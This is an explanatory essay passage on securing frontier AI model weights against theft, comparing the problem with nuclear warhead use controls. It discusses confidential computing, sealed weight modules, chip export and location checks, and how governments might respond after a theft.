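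The Department of Defense guide *Nuclear Surety* lists other use controls. One lets personnel disable essential parts of a warhead on command. Another detects attempts to reach critical parts and automatically damages or destroys those parts. Not every weapon has all of these controls.

Anderson quotes an assessment that even a thief with drawings and the abilities of a national weapons laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. Outsiders can't check this, but the same standard would be demanding for any lock on model weights, which would have to hold after a highly capable thief had already taken them.

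The locks spread slowly, and people did not always use them properly. Development began in about 1961, yet twenty years later roughly half of the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, although Anderson notes that people disagree about which code this was.

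The National Academies think a state that gave terrorists a warhead could help them override the warhead's controls. Without such help, the group might still remove the fissile material and try to build a bomb from it, though the National Academies consider this a remote possibility. A good lock on model weights would similarly leave the thief with much more work.

### Weights that stay encrypted

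Companies can encrypt weights in storage and while sending them over a network, but *AI Security Priorities* points out that a computer must decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by running the model in an isolated part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read.

NVIDIA describes how its chips load an encrypted model. The hardware first produces a signed report, called an attestation, to prove that the protected area is secure. A separate key service checks the report and releases the decryption key only if the report passes. The hardware then decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

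A thief who copied the encrypted file from a hard drive would have a terabyte or more of data that was useless without the key. Renting chips would not help, because the key service would send the key only to machines it had approved. The thief would have to steal the key too or find an unencrypted copy.

Encryption can't protect weights that someone has already decrypted, because any suitable computer can run them without a key. A warhead's lock stays inside it after a theft, but a decrypted file has no lock. An employee with permission to export the weights could create such a file, and so could a hacker who found a flaw in the approved software. Attestation can show which program is running but not whether that program has a flaw.

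The developer also has to protect every copy. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own computers and laptops. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* adds that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre that a company uses.

The technology has improved quickly. AI chips have supported it only since 2023, and in early 2025 Brundage wrote that the available features could not handle models as large as the ones companies were selling. He also thought nobody had tested the features enough to trust them against serious attackers.

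The first of these problems now looks much smaller. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared an eight-chip server's performance with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection slowed the running of models by about 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. Poorly configured software ran 30 to 40 per cent slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which gives them an interest in a low figure. NVIDIA has the same interest, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* claims up to 98 per cent of normal performance. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, but NVIDIA also offers the protection on larger systems. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips.

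There is less evidence that the protection would withstand a determined attack. Asad and Grunseid measured its cost but did not test its security. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip designers have traded some resistance to physical attack for speed, so the developer must trust the cloud company to guard the machines. *AI Security Priorities* adds that even the best systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights.

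Confidential computing would be most effective against a criminal who broke into a storage system or a cloud company's employee who tried to read a customer's model. A state that could bribe the right person or get its own people into the building would be much more likely to get past it. Developers still want this protection. According to *AI Security Priorities*, OpenAI has called for it on AI chips, Anthropic has published a joint design paper, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models.

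### A sealed device for the weights

*AI Security Priorities* also proposes a stronger barrier, the secure weight module. The weights would stay inside a tamper-resistant device that did all the calculations. The device would take in requests and return answers, but it would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. Fixed circuits would keep the stored weights apart from the memory that held the answers. The device would erase its contents if it detected an attempt to open it.

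A module that erased its memory would be the closest counterpart to a warhead with use controls, and it might be better in one respect. It would leave a thief with only chips, while a warhead that wrecks its own mechanism still contains plutonium or uranium, which a terrorist group could not make for itself.

Nobody has built a complete secure weight module. Banks and internet companies already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices, but those devices do fairly simple calculations. The module would need the equivalent of a full AI chip inside it, and a model the size of Kimi K3 would need several chips working together. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance that could withstand a state would take between 18 months and four years. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that the whole module is several years from production.

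Even a perfect module would leave two ways to obtain the weights or much of the model's ability. The proposed module only runs models, so the developer would still have to guard the weights during training and transfer to the module. Customers could also copy much of the model's ability through distillation. The designers could make this harder by hiding the model's reasoning, adding small random errors or watching for suspicious patterns of requests, but *AI Security Priorities* calls preventing distillation an open problem for many uses of AI.

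### Keeping thieves away from computers

If a thief has decrypted weights, governments and cloud companies could still make the model harder to run. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Such controls can limit how many copies of a stolen model a state runs, but they can't stop a state that already has data centres from running it. Cloud companies might check their customers' identities, but such a state doesn't need to rent from them.

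Location checks would help enforce export controls by showing whether someone had smuggled chips abroad. A trusted server could send a chip a message and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer.

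In 2025, members of the US Congress proposed requiring location checks for chips. The checks would not reveal what a chip was running, so they would not detect a stolen model on legally purchased chips. A state could also disconnect its chips from the internet. Their failure to respond to the checks might arouse suspicion, but the chips would keep working unless their maker had designed them to stop when they did not receive regular permission to run. Chips sold before such a rule took effect might have no location check.

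Identity checks by cloud companies would be more effective against criminals and terrorists, who are more likely to need rented chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such checks might stop a terrorist cell whose members were already on a watch list. A more careful group could use a front company, a stolen account or a provider in a country without such rules.

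A cloud company would also find it hard to tell a thief from its honest customers. A few dozen chips are enough to run a model like K3, and many ordinary businesses rent that many. The company could compare customers' files with a list of stolen ones, but changing a single weight would defeat an exact comparison. Methods that tolerate small changes would require the company to inspect its customers' private models. Confidential computing, which can protect a developer's weights on someone else's computers, would make that inspection impossible and hide a thief's copy as well.

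### What a government could do after a theft

The Department of Defense plans in case thieves get a nuclear weapon. Its guards must deny thieves access to the weapons and, if that fails, do whatever is necessary to regain control immediately. The agency that builds the weapons also develops ways to recover lost or stolen ones.

The American government had no comparable plan for weights when Wasil, Smith and colleagues wrote *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They considered how the government would cope if a foreign state stole a very powerful model with an insider's help. They thought it would have few options, because nobody could "unrelease" the weights and any solution might need the agreement of everyone who held a copy. They concluded that most of the preparation should be preventive.

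Wasil and colleagues also found gaps in the government's general preparations for AI emergencies. Its National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They recommended written plans for particular emergencies, regular drills, a clearer division of responsibility among agencies, a permanent response unit, and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Their exercise used imagined scenarios, so it identified missing plans but did not test how well officials would improvise.

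*AI Security Priorities* says that, as of July 2026, plans for security incidents still largely leave out model theft, and that there is no clear way to detect it, trace it or repair the damage. The experts it consulted ranked better incident plans third among all its proposals for cost-effectiveness. But many of the responses it lists, such as cutting off access, freezing fine-tuning or returning to an earlier version of the model, affect only the developer's own systems. They might stop an intruder from taking more, but would not affect a copy that had already been stolen.

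Developers have made some commitments to report thefts. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, asks for a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft has led to death or injury, which would often be too late. Such rules matter because a company may have good reasons to keep a theft quiet. Brundage points out that a theft could harm national security without harming the company, as long as the public never found out.

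A quick warning of the theft would give defenders some time before the thief could use the model fully. The developer still has the original and usually has far more chips than the thief. It could use the model to search widely used software for the weaknesses that the stolen copy would find, then report them to the software's makers. Those companies would have to write fixes and their customers would have to install them, which can take months. A capable thief might need only days or weeks to get the model running, so the warning would protect some targets but probably not most.

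Strengthening defences against biological weapons in that time would be harder. Governments could ask companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully. However, in a separate scenario about a published model, Wasil and colleagues imagine AI helping someone design a pathogen that such checks would miss. Stockpiling medical equipment and improving disease surveillance take much longer than a few weeks, so governments would have to do most of this before any theft.

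Tracing a stolen model could help governments punish or deter the thief. A developer could train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then put that question to any model it suspected of being a stolen copy. It could also give each cloud company a slightly different version, which might reveal where a leak began. These marks would be useful if the thief sold access to the model or published it. If an intelligence service kept its copy private, nobody else could ask the secret question, and fine-tuning might weaken the mark.

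Even a clear mark would not show who took the weights. The National Academies warn of a related problem for nuclear investigators, which is that a state might alter a weapon to disguise its origin or make another country look responsible. Without convincing evidence, a government could not safely retaliate, and a thief who expected this would have less to fear. *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as the most important task, but the strategy would depend on investigators being able to identify the state responsible.

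### Preventing theft or preparing for it

Efforts to prevent theft may fail, which is the main reason for developers not to put nearly all their resources into them, even though all these barriers have serious weaknesses. RAND divides AI security into five levels, from stopping amateurs to withstanding a state that has made the company a priority target. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were between the second and third levels, although she had no public figures to rely on.

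Thiergart helps lead a group of about 40 people that wants to give American companies the option of reaching the highest security level by 2028. She called this "really, really hard" and did not know whether a company could still run models for customers under such strict security. She still thought the effort was worthwhile because it would at least make attacks much more expensive.

Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think companies can't stop the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much. He accepts many of their points, including that AI companies depend on complicated products from many suppliers, and that a company that halved its research speed to become more secure would lose to its competitors. He also doubts that companies can keep most of their techniques secret.

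He thinks weights are different because they are huge files that few people need to access directly. Customers and most researchers can use a model, or even fine-tune it, through a controlled connection. In his plan, several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights out of a data centre. Hardware on the cables would allow only certain kinds of data through, up to a fixed amount each day.

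Limiting outgoing data to the volume of text a model produces might slow the theft of its weights. One copy of Kimi K3 producing 900 tokens a second, at about four bytes of text each, sends out roughly 0.3 gigabytes a day. At that rate, sending out the model's 1,561 gigabytes of weights would take about 14 years. But a large company runs thousands of copies, and 5,000 of them together would send out that much text in a day. The limit would therefore work well against an intruder who controlled one group of machines, but badly against one who controlled the whole data centre's traffic.

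Brundage also argues from precedent. Countries have kept nuclear weapons ready for use for decades without terrorists stealing one, and internet companies routinely protect cryptographic keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The keys are the better comparison with model weights, because people use them constantly and a thief could copy them. But a key fits inside a simple sealed device, and nobody has yet built an equivalent device for a large AI model.

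His argument is a good reason to build stronger protection, but it does not show that companies have it. Until they do, they and their governments have to prepare for a capable state to succeed in stealing weights. Preparing need not take much money from prevention, because different organisations pay for most of the later defences and those defences have other uses. A hospital that repairs its network is safer from human criminals and open-weight models as well as stolen ones. If Haigh is right that open-weight models will catch up with GPT-6 Astra in hacking during 2027, the hospital would need the repairs soon even if nobody stole any weights.

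Most of a developer's security budget should go to preventing theft, along with the comparatively cheap work of detecting it and planning whom to warn. Governments can do more than developers after a theft. Identity checks and better-defended networks could stop some criminals from misusing a leaked model, even if they did little against a state.

None of those defences would help if a rival government stole a model that sped up AI research and used it quietly in its own laboratories. The government would not need to attack a network or order biological material. Brundage does not want the most expensive security for every model, but models like this one are among those that most warrant it.
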